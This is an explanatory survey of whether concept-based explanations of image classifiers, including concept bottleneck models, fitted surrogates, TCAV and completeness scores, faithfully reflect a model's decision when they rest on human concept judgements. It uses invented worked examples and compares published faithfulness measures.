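# Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations That Rely on Human Concept Judgements

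## How a concept-based explanation is built, and where people's judgements enter

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A scene classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "bedroom" or "golf course". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. There may be thousands of activations, and few correspond to anything people have a word for, so users get a label without a reason they can check.

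A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's output in terms of concepts, as in "bedroom, because there is a bed". Many other explanation methods score individual pixels. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that such scores show which parts of a picture mattered, but not at the level of abstraction at which people reason. A concept is a property that a person can name and judge present or absent in an input, such as "bed", "striped" or "curved beak". In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) formally treat a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

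Definitions of "concept" vary, though. In their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) quote one that counts only features important to the model's decision, but adopt a more common one that counts any notion natural language can describe. Under the definition they adopt, "bed" is a concept even if no network has anything corresponding to it. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that stands for the activations a network produces on relevant inputs. The word can therefore refer to something in the picture or something in the network, and experiments are needed to find out whether the two match.

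### The linear form

A widely used form of explanation is a weighted sum. Number the concepts from 1 to $m$, and let $v_j$ be the value of concept $j$ for the input, 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score of class $k$ is

$$s_k(v) = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj}\, v_j$$

where the bias $b_k$ is a constant for the class and the weight $w_{kj}$ is the amount that concept $j$ adds or takes away. The explanation's own output is the class with the highest score.

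*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives such a sum for a scene classifier's output "bedroom". The sum has 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee-table, +1.3 sky, −1.3 sofa, −1.0 drinking-glass and −0.9 television. It makes sense that living-room furniture counts against "bedroom", but it is odder that sky counts in favour.

The same researchers wrote a shorter example for lay readers that includes the bias. The score for "golf course" starts from a bias of 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87.

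A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other four concepts scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. A photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78. "Street" scores higher on that photograph, at 5.83, so the explanation outputs "street".

This arithmetic does not specify where the values $v_j$ come from. Suppose a second viewer notices a clubhouse at the edge of the first photograph and ticks "building". The golf-course score drops from 8.17 to 6.23, but the classifier's output does not change because the pixels are the same.

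### Models that compute concepts and models that do not

Some models compute concept values as an intermediate step. The networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) have two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns that list into the output, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Since $f$ receives nothing else, the input can affect the output only through $\hat{c}$. Training requires images with both class labels and concept labels, but the trained model predicts the concepts itself.

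One of their two test cases was CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The bird model's bottleneck has 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ is a single linear layer, so the model actually computes the weighted sum. The other test case was grading arthritis from knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a small three-layer network as $f$. That model also has a concept vector, but no single table of weights. In two of the three training schemes for the bird models, $f$ receives raw concept scores, which can take any real value, rather than a yes or no. These scores can carry information about the output class beyond what the named concepts express, which is called leakage.

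An ordinary classifier has no such layer. When a network learns to go straight from pixels to scene classes, nobody designates any of its activations as "bed". To explain the network in terms of concepts, a researcher has to fit something to it after training.

The "bedroom" sum is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate another model's outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues took a network trained to distinguish 365 scene classes and ran it on a probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels, typically not the images used in training. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, to predict from the concept labels which class the network had returned, whether or not that class was correct. They penalised large weights to favour explanations with few concepts, and could vary the penalty to produce explanations with 4 to 64 concepts. The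 regression's only inputs are the concept labels, so it uses no pixels or activations. Its weights reflect how the network's outputs correlate with human labels across the probe images, which may be how the sky came to count towards "bedroom", and a different probe dataset gives different weights.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, does use the network's internal state. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples: a set of pictures of striped things, say, and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations at a chosen layer. The direction $u$ perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, then stands for "striped". For each zebra picture they compute whether a tiny step along $u$ would raise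 the network's zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it would:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla z_k(a(x)) \cdot u > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of inputs with class label $k$, $a(x)$ is the layer's activations, and $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ as a function of those activations. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

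Network dissection attaches concepts to single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Network Dissection* together with Broden, a dataset that labels objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they take the image regions where its activation is in the top 0.5% and compare them with the regions labelled with each of 1,197 concepts. They divide the area the two sets of regions share by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but they report that the ranking of networks remains stable when it is changed.

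TCAV gives a number for a concept and a whole class, and network dissection captions units without showing how those units affect the output, so neither method yields a weighted sum for one photograph. A linear explanation can also be fitted inside the network. Yeh and colleagues describe a method that rewrites a class's final-layer weights as a sum of concept directions, so the concept values come from the activations and nobody has to look at the photograph.

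All of these methods work only if the network represents the concept in a readable form, which it may not. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a standard bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for values read directly from a bottleneck. They add that even an accurate probe would not show that the concept affects the prediction.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models fall between the two settings. The builder freezes a trained network, fits a projection from its activations to concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. The concept labels come from a separate dataset such as Broden or from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The resulting model computes a concept vector and predicts from it, but it is a new model, and its outputs can differ from those of a classifier already running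 on the frozen network. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random projections, which have no meaning, can support competitive accuracy, so accurate classification is poor evidence that a score named "bed" tracks beds.

### Three lists of concept values

One photograph can have up to three lists of concept values, and the formula accepts any of them.

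| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | input | the photograph or text that the model receives |
| $\hat{y}$ | model output | the class that the model returns for $x$ |
| $\hat{c}$ | model concept vector | the concept values that the model itself computes for $x$, if it computes any |
| $h$ | human concept vector | the concept values that a person assigns to $x$ |
| $c$ | reference labels | the dataset's concept labels for $x$, which researchers treat as correct |

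The score of class $k$ is $s_k(\hat{c})$ when computed from the model's concept values, $s_k(h)$ when computed from a person's, and $s_k(c)$ when computed from the dataset's. For an ordinary classifier with a surrogate, only $s_k(h)$ and $s_k(c)$ exist.

Reference labels are also human judgements. In CUB, each original label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert. Koh and colleagues then took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", every crow picture got it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that this step introduces its own artefacts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some pictures carry labels for body parts that are out of sight. In the x-ray data, a single reader assessed most of the concepts.

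### Where people enter

People's judgements enter at three points. People label the data used to train the model or fit the explanation, they can supply the concept values for a particular input, and they rate the result.

Methods use the labels differently. In a bottleneck model, $g$ learns to reproduce them, and in one of Koh and colleagues' training schemes $f$ learns from them too, although in use it receives $g$'s predictions. In a surrogate, the labels are the regression's only description of the image. People also choose the vocabulary of concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, complain that earlier methods could test only concepts that somebody had thought to label. Their algorithm groups similar image segments by their activations. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys, which an analyst might well not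 have tried, above the ball. Using human labels at this stage leaves open whether the finished explanation describes a computation in the model or a regularity linking what annotators see to what the model outputs. For a bottleneck model, a related question is whether training on "curved beak" labels produces a score that responds to curved beaks.

The user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues is the clearest example of judgements about a single input. Of its 125 participants, the 100 who received concept explanations looked at a photograph, ticked the concepts they saw, watched the scores of four scene classes update, and guessed which class the model had predicted. The scores they saw were $s_k(h)$, and the instructions warned them that these followed "your concept selections, not the model's". With a bottleneck model, a person can go further and intervene by replacing a value in $\hat{c}$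 and recomputing the output, as a radiologist might after deciding that a supposed bone spur is an artefact. In both cases, it is unclear at first whether the resulting score explains the decision the model made or the one it would have made had it agreed with the person. It is equally unclear what a person's accuracy at spotting concepts shows about the explanation.

In the last step, people grade the results. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described them. For the highest convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's captions, compared with 91% of human-written captions. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to pick the odd one out among six image segments. The participants were right 99% of the time with the algorithm's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled ones.

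Researchers disagree about what such grades measure. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility, since anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. That seems too strong for Bau and colleagues' raters, who were looking at what activates a unit, so their answers do bear on whether the caption fits. But their argument does hold for the further claim that the unit contributes to the output, because the patches give no information about that. If human approval cannot settle faithfulness, another test is needed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language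 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

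## The model's actual decision and the decision it would make on human concept judgements

A weighted sum can have exactly the right weights and still give the wrong reason for an output, because a person and a model may put different concept values into it. Take an invented example: a concept bottleneck model with three concepts and two classes, whose label predictor computes

$$s_{\text{bedroom}} = 4\,\text{bed} - 2\,\text{sofa} + 1\,\text{window}, \qquad s_{\text{living room}} = -1\,\text{bed} + 3\,\text{sofa}$$

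A photograph shows a daybed, a couch made for sleeping on, beside a window. The model detects a sofa and a window, so bedroom scores −2 + 1 = −1, living room scores 3, and the output is "living room". A person ticks "bed" and "window" instead. With those concepts, the same weights give bedroom 5 and living room −1. The resulting explanation is "bedroom, because there is a bed", even though the model's actual output was "living room".

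Comparing the two outputs reveals that mismatch, but it would miss the one in a second invented photograph, where the outputs agree and the concepts differ. The model detects only a window and outputs "bedroom" by 1 to 0, while the person ticks only a bed, which gives "bedroom" by 4 to −1.

| Photograph | Whose values | Concepts present | Bedroom | Living room | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
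| Daybed by a window | model | sofa, window | −1 | 3 | living room |
| Daybed by a window | person | bed, window | 5 | −1 | bedroom |
| Second photograph | model | window | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| Second photograph | person | bed | 4 | −1 | bedroom |

Two outputs can therefore be the same for different reasons. Four of the eight possible lists of values give "bedroom" (window alone, bed alone, bed and window, and all three), so nobody can tell from the output which list produced it.

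The difference has testable consequences. If painting over the window in the second photograph changes only the window value, the model's scores are tied at 0, while the person's account still predicts "bedroom" by a comfortable margin. Removing the bed instead leaves the model's output unchanged, but the person's account then predicts a tie.

### The argument by premises

The example illustrates a general argument:

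1. An explanation is faithful to the process behind an output only if it cites what took part in producing that output.
2. The concept values in the explanation are a person's judgements of the input.
3. Those judgements took no part in producing the output.
4. So the explanation describes a hypothetical decision, the one the model would have made on the person's values, unless those values coincide with the model's own.

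The opening premise follows Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. *FACE* (2025), which presents a method for extracting concepts from a network, likewise counts an explanation as faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the model uses.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, uses a different definition. It counts an explanation as faithful if it makes an observer better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. Under this predictive definition premise 1 is false, since a statement about something that played no part in the model's decision could still improve an observer's predictions. The explanation of the second photograph is still unfaithful, however, because an observer who believed it would wrongly predict the effect of painting over the window.

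Premise 3 concerns only this person's judgement of this photograph and the output the model has already given. That output would have been the same if the person had ticked different boxes. The premise is compatible with people's labels for other photographs having shaped the model during training. It is also compatible with interventions, where a person's value does enter the computation but produces a new output.

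The "unless" in the conclusion matters a good deal. Where a value came from does not determine whether it is correct about the model. If the model had also registered a bed, then "the bed added 4" would be true of its decision, even though the person never looked inside. A person's tick can be evidence of the model's value in the way that one thermometer is evidence of what another in the same room reads. So the argument does not show that explanations built on human judgements are false. It shows that they assume an agreement which somebody has to check. (One can also reply that a concept value is a fact about the photograph and belongs to neither party, but the explanation is then about how scenes relate to outputs.)

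An explanation can be unfaithful even when a person and the model agree on which concepts are present. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" is active for every cardinal, but "has crest" drives the prediction. A person and the model would agree that the plumage is red, yet an explanation based on plumage would cite a concept that had no effect on the prediction. If the label predictor is linear, its weights show which concepts have no effect, but most networks don't have a set of weights linking each concept to each label.

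Rountree and colleagues try to make the two decisions agree through training. They attach a new network to a frozen one and give each concept its own vector. During training they penalise the network if switching on a concept that the labels mark absent changes the output, or if the separate contributions of the concepts marked present do not add up to the correct output. The dataset's labels determine which concepts ought to matter, so training pushes the model's actual decision towards the one it would make on human judgements. A fixed weighted sum could not meet the requirement about absent concepts, since switching on "bed" always adds 4 to the bedroom score. The causal claims apply only to the new network, not to outputs that the frozen one produced on its own.

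### Whether there is a concept stage to agree with

In a bottleneck model, the hypothetical decision is well defined once we specify which concept values change. The label predictor receives only concept values, so if the concept stage had agreed with the person, the model would have computed $f(h)$ instead of $f(\hat{c})$. If the person viewing the daybed overrules only the model's value for "bed", all three concepts are present and "bedroom" wins by 3 to 2. If the person's whole list replaces the model's, the result is 5 to −1.

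*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that in existing models, correcting one concept does not change closely correlated ones, and proposes a design in which it does. In such a model, marking a bed as present might also lower the sofa value. If the label predictor takes raw scores, one must also choose a number to represent a human's tick. These choices determine which hypothetical is being tested, and the model's decision can be computed for each.

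An ordinary classifier may have no concept stage that could have agreed or disagreed. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, turn this into something one can test. They call a network $F$ concept-decomposable if a function $p$ from inputs to concept values, followed by a function $q$ from concept values to classes, approximates it well:

$$F(x) \approx q(p(x))$$

To estimate $p$, they train a small classifier for each concept on the network's activations, using whichever layer predicts that concept best. To estimate $q$, they fit a simple model from the predicted concepts to the network's outputs. They then measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two steps together reproduce the network's output.

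On computer-generated images of simple shapes, fidelity was 100% when the task was to name the shape and 99.3% when it was to name the combination of shape and size. On the bird photographs, with 112 concepts, fidelity was 74.4%. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird classifier is not concept-decomposable and must rely on information other than those concepts.

That reading of the result is reasonable, but the definition sets no threshold for "well", and low fidelity could also come from poor estimates of $p$. High fidelity would not have proved the opposite either, since Schmalwasser and colleagues' meaningless random projections also supported accurate classification. Still, for roughly a quarter of the bird photographs, the reconstructed concept stage leads to a different class from the network's, and for those photographs it is hard to say what "had the network agreed with the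 person" would refer to.

When a surrogate is fitted directly to human labels, the score $s_k(h)$ is the surrogate's output on a person's values, so the explanation describes the surrogate rather than the original model. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted such a surrogate to a network that separates indoor from outdoor scenes. Using six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling), it reproduced 95.7% of the network's outputs. The surrogate summarises those outputs very well, but this does not show whether the network has anything corresponding to "ceiling" or relies on light and colour instead.

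Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same point about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model with race as an input to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula containing race could match the outputs of a model that never receives it. Outsiders cannot tell from the fit whether COMPAS depends on race beyond those correlations. Rudin prefers to call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. Even that term may be too strong for a surrogate evaluated on one person's ticks, because the surrogate can then predict a class the network did not output.

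How often this happens depends on the task, but a user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues provides one measurement. Participants saw only photographs for which the surrogate, given the reference labels, returned the network's own class. When the surrogate used the participants' judgements of eight concepts instead, it scored the network's class highest of the four classes 64.8% of the time on average. In the other third or so of cases, the participants' judgements did not lead to the network's class, as in the daybed example, except that this network could not have taken their judgements as input.

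### Weights that hold in general

One objection is that the argument shows too little, because an explanation of this kind combines a rule with some values, and the person supplies only the values. In the invented model, the rule "a bed adds 4 to the bedroom score" is true of every photograph, including the one of the daybed. The person who reports this rule describes the model correctly, even though they are mistaken about one input.

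This objection holds for a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, because the weights in the explanation are the weights the model uses in its computation. But the explanation still doesn't answer the original question. Someone who asks why the model classified the daybed photograph as "living room" learns how beds count in general, but nothing about the sofa value that decided this case.

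A surrogate's weights are themselves estimates. *ELUDE* contains a rare comparison of estimated weights with real ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues took a trained bottleneck model for birds, treated it as opaque, and fitted a regression from people's concept labels to the model's outputs. The regression reproduced 29.4% of the outputs. For each species, they compared the ten concepts with the largest weights in the regression with the ten with the largest weights in the model, and on average the two lists shared two concepts. Two random selections of ten from the 112 concepts would share about 0.9 on average, so the regression did better than chance, but it would have misled a user about most of the concepts the model weighted most heavily.

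The comparison is a difficult test for the method. The regression learned 200 species from about 3,500 photographs, roughly 17 per species, and weight can shift between correlated concepts without changing the output much. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that the species-level labels used in training match the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Ramaswamy and colleagues also suspect leakage in the model's continuous scores. None of these possibilities supports the objection, because any of them can also affect a surrogate in normal use, when there are no true weights to compare it with.

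A weaker version of the objection relies on many outputs instead of one. *BELLA* (2023), which fits local linear explanations to opaque models, concedes that we cannot know after the fact whether the named features contributed to a single output, since the model could have produced it at random. But if many inputs with similar feature values receive similar outputs, we can infer that the features *may* have contributed. This seems right, and about as strong as the evidence allows. The inference is also easier when the features are the model's own inputs. Concept labels never enter the network, so using them requires an extra step from "people see beds in these photographs" to "the network represents beds".

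*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if two routes always reach the same result. The first is to run the model and translate its output into human terms. The second is to translate the input into human terms and have the user infer the answer. The definition requires agreement on every possible input because agreement on a single case is not enough. Both routes end at "bedroom" for the second invented photograph, for example. Nobody can check all possible inputs directly. Even black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels come in $2^{100}$ versions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and agreement on the ones tested does not guarantee agreement on the rest.

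Barbiero and colleagues show that the task becomes manageable under two conditions: the output depends on the input only through a small set of concepts, and each concept applies to the same objects after translation. For the invented model, there would then be only eight lists to check. A strict bottleneck meets the first condition by design. The daybed violates the second because it counts as a bed in the person's vocabulary and as a sofa in the model's. One cannot assume that an ordinary classifier meets either condition.

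### Checking agreement concept by concept

The explanation assumes that the model's concept judgements agree with the human ones. In a bottleneck model, anybody can check this by printing the two concept vectors side by side. For the daybed, they would agree on the window and differ on the bed and the sofa.

Agreement on single concepts can be much higher than agreement on whole lists of concepts. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* reports both for a standard bottleneck model on three datasets, comparing the model's values with the reference labels. The last column of the table gives the share of whole lists that would match if errors on different concepts were independent, calculated by multiplication.

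| Dataset | Concepts | Single values that match | Whole lists that match | Whole lists if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (CUB) | 112 | 96.4% | 36.4% | 1.6% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 8 | 83.7% | 38.1% | 24.1% |
| Animals (AWA2) | 85 | 97.9% | 80.3% | 16.5% |

Errors evidently cluster in some photographs, so a user can infer little about a particular photograph from a high average accuracy. The bird model gets about four values per photograph wrong on average, but since more than a third of photographs have no errors, the others average more than six. To measure this clustering, Kazhdan and colleagues proposed the share of inputs with at least $m$ wrong concepts. For the concepts they extracted from the ordinary bird classifier, a quarter of the test photographs had four or more wrong.

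Not every disagreement matters equally, however. When the person's values replace the model's in a linear label predictor, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ changes by

$$\sum_{j} (w_{kj} - w_{lj})(h_j - \hat{c}_j)$$

For the daybed photograph, adding the bed raises the lead of "bedroom" over "living room" by 5, and removing the sofa raises it by another 5, from −4 to 6. A disagreement about the window would have changed the lead by only 1, so it makes sense to first check the concepts whose weights differ most between the two classes. An explanation can also be partly right. "The window added 1 to the bedroom score" is true of the model's actual decision, though the window counted against "living room", the class that won.

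The objection is therefore sound for bottleneck models, and it provides a procedure for establishing the "unless" clause. The procedure cannot establish that a score named "bed" responds to beds. For an ordinary classifier, there are only estimated concept values to compare with. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection from activations to concept scores faithful if its scores match the true concept labels as closely as possible on average over the images of the task. This is a different sense of "faithful" because it concerns how well scores match labels, not what produced an output. They also point out that a projection learned on one collection of images can fail on another in which the same concepts look different. When a vision-language model supplies the labels, they add, consistent mistakes, such as always marking sky and clouds together, do more damage than random ones, which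 can cancel out. Agreement measured on a probe dataset may therefore not hold for the photographs that a user wants explained.

### Hypothetical decisions that are useful in themselves

Someone might accept the whole argument and not object to these explanations. It can be worth knowing what a model would decide from a person's concept judgements, regardless of what it actually decided.

Vision researchers used hypothetical decisions this way years before concept bottleneck models. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding*, Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues (2014) investigated which component was limiting the performance of a scene-understanding system. The system was a conditional random field, a model that scores many labels together so that each can influence the others. It divided a photograph into segments and jointly predicted what each segment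 showed, which objects were present and what type of scene it was.

The researchers replaced one component at a time with answers from crowdworkers and measured how the whole system performed. More than 500 people completed about 300,000 small tasks. Workers had to do a component's job in isolation, so for the segment component they saw only the pixels of one segment and chose among 21categories such as grass, cow and car. When a trial showed them the larger window available to the machine component, they were right 99.2% of the time, so that setup would have revealed little about the component's job.

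People were less accurate than the machine on isolated segments (72.2% against 77.4%), yet the system's segmentation accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.3% when it used their answers. People were better at recognising scenes (90.4% against 81.8%), but using their scene judgements in the system made little difference to segmentation.

After several other explanations failed, the researchers found one in the types of mistakes that people and the machine component made. The machine component, which used a window of 200 × 200 pixels, confused objects with their surroundings, such as birds with grass, while people confused things that look alike, such as boats and aeroplanes. The rest of the system could make better use of answers with the human type of error. Mottaghi and colleagues then trained a version of the machine component with smaller windows and added it to the original one, which raised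 segmentation accuracy to 79.6% without human input.

The hypothetical decision thus led to a real improvement, which didn't depend on claiming that it explained the system's original outputs. It also differed from $f(h)$, because the researchers relearned the system's parameters after every replacement. The 82.3% is therefore the result for a system adapted to people's answers, and we don't know what the system would have output from those answers with its original weights.

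Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) later used the same idea in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, where people simulated repairs to the components of an image-captioning system to estimate which repair would improve the captions most. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the idea to concept-based models in a synthetic task about robots. The benchmark compares a model's accuracy before and after correcting up to one, up to three or all of the concepts it predicts with low confidence. The corrections come from a perfect source, an expert or a language model. They make most models more accurate when the concepts are well chosen, but make some less accurate when the concept set was generated automatically.

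Because the benchmark's designers know which concept is missing, they can also trace failures to their causes. One model design represents "present" and "absent" with two learned vectors. These vectors are nearly identical for a concept that the model's detector cannot recognise, so a person's correction to that concept hardly changes the model's decision.

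## What faithfulness means and how it is scored

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness does not specify how to measure it. Some researchers test whether the explanation alone leads to the model's output (output reproduction). Others test whether the output changes when they remove the cited concept from the model's internal state or add it (internal reliance). A third group tests whether the model's concept scores match human labels (label agreement). All of them call the result faithfulness, but the same explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

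### Reproducing the model's output

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give a general formula for output reproduction. Let $F(x)$ be the model's scores for all classes on input $x$, $E(x)$ the explanation, $S$ a surrogate that turns the explanation back into class scores, and $d$ a measure of how far apart two sets of scores are:

$$\text{Faith}(E; d, S) = \int d\big(F(x),\, S(E(x))\big)\, dx$$

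Lower values are better, despite the name. An explanation is completely faithful in this sense if $S$ returns the model's scores for every possible input. In practice, researchers average over a test set, and the result depends heavily on their choice of $S$ and $d$. If $d$ is 0 when the top classes match and 1 when they differ, the average is one minus fidelity.

Jacovi and Goldberg say the use of fidelity rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second photograph in the daybed example violates this assumption, because the person's concept list and the model's both lead to "bedroom" but for different reasons. Low fidelity is therefore good evidence against an explanation, but high fidelity is much weaker evidence for it.

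A related measure is the completeness score, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced to test whether a set of concepts is enough to account for a model's predictions. They compute concept scores $v(x)$ from the activations $a(x)$ at some layer, train a function $r$ to turn those scores back into activations, and let the rest of the network, $z$, classify the result. With $y$ the correct class and $\rho$ the accuracy of random guessing,

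$$\eta = \frac{\sup_r P\big[y = \arg\max_k z_k(r(v(x)))\big] - \rho}{P\big[y = \arg\max_k z_k(a(x))\big] - \rho}$$

If the network is right on 90% of inputs, guessing is right on 50%, and the concept route is right on 80%, completeness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The score applies to the set of concepts as a whole. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, when it rises to 1.

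The $y$ in this formula is the dataset's label, not the model's output. In a two-class task, if the network and the concept route were each wrong on a different 10% of inputs, they would disagree on 20% of inputs, but completeness would still be 1. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) replace $y$ with the model's output, because whether a borrower eventually repays a loan does not affect how much the borrower's profession influenced the model's decision. They also prove that, for a single yes-or-no concept and a two-class model, this version depends only on how well the concept's presence predicts the output. Computing it therefore requires no access to the network, but correlation alone is enough to raise it.

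### Kumar and Ahuja's comparison

Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that automatically discover concepts as directions in a network's activations and score each concept's importance for each class. Nearly every paper that proposed such a method also introduced its own faithfulness measure, so nobody could compare the scores.

Two of the existing measures test how well an explanation reproduces the network's output. ICE-Eval, from the ICE method, rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the network's last layer. C-SHAP-Eval is the completeness score, with a small network of about a million parameters as $r$. Neither uses the importances, although users see them, and neither counts errors across all classes.

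Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible because it stands for the calculation a reader has to do mentally to get from the explanation to the output. If that calculation takes a million parameters, a good score says little about what the reader can learn. Their own measure, SURF (short for surrogate faithfulness), uses a weighted sum, where $\alpha_{kj}$ is the importance of concept $j$ for class $k$ and $p_{kj}(x)$ is its value:

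$$\hat{z}_k(x) = \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, p_{kj}(x)$$

They compare these scores with the network's in two ways. The score error is the average absolute difference over all classes. For the probability error, they convert both sets of scores into probabilities $q_k$ and $\hat{q}_k$ and average $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - \hat{q}_k|$ over inputs. This error ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the two sets to match. They report both errors because probabilities give most weight to the top class, while raw scores have no common scale across models.

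They checked the measures on explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance. They took an image classifier with 101 object classes and used the weights of its last layer as a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concept directions too. Each cell below gives the share of images for which the explanation and the classifier had the same top class, followed by the probability error.

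| Explanation | ICE-Eval | C-SHAP-Eval | SURF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's own weights | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE-Eval gives random importances a perfect score because it doesn't use them. C-SHAP-Eval rates a completely random explanation far above the perfect one. An exact solution existed for the perfect explanation, so the 9% presumably reflects a failure to train the extra network. Such failures are a reason not to use an extra network. SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, although it had the advantage that its weighted sum has the same form as the layer that supplied the perfect explanation.

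With random importances (middle row), the surrogate still picked the network's top class 97.5% of the time but misplaced most of the probability. A study that reports only fidelity would miss this error. *FACE* reports a similar case in which two methods preserved the top class for pictures of English springers but considerably changed the probabilities.

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods, each limited to five concepts per class. ICE and *CRAFT* (2022) split activations into parts that can add up but not cancel. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, and C-SHAP searches for concepts with high completeness. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD does the same after cutting images into segments. The last method is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features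 at a time. Rank correlation in the table is 1 when the surrogate ranks all the classes in the same order as the network.

| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation | Probability error | Score error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 0.628 | 3.33 |
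| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.932 | 3.40 |

On a second task, predicting face attributes, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder did much better than chance. On a third, estimating age, the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.67 years on average, while CDISCO's was off by 32.6 years. The sparse autoencoder's lead also depended on the network. With VGG11, an older object classifier, the autoencoder's probability error rose to 0.567 and it matched the top class on only 62.4% of images.

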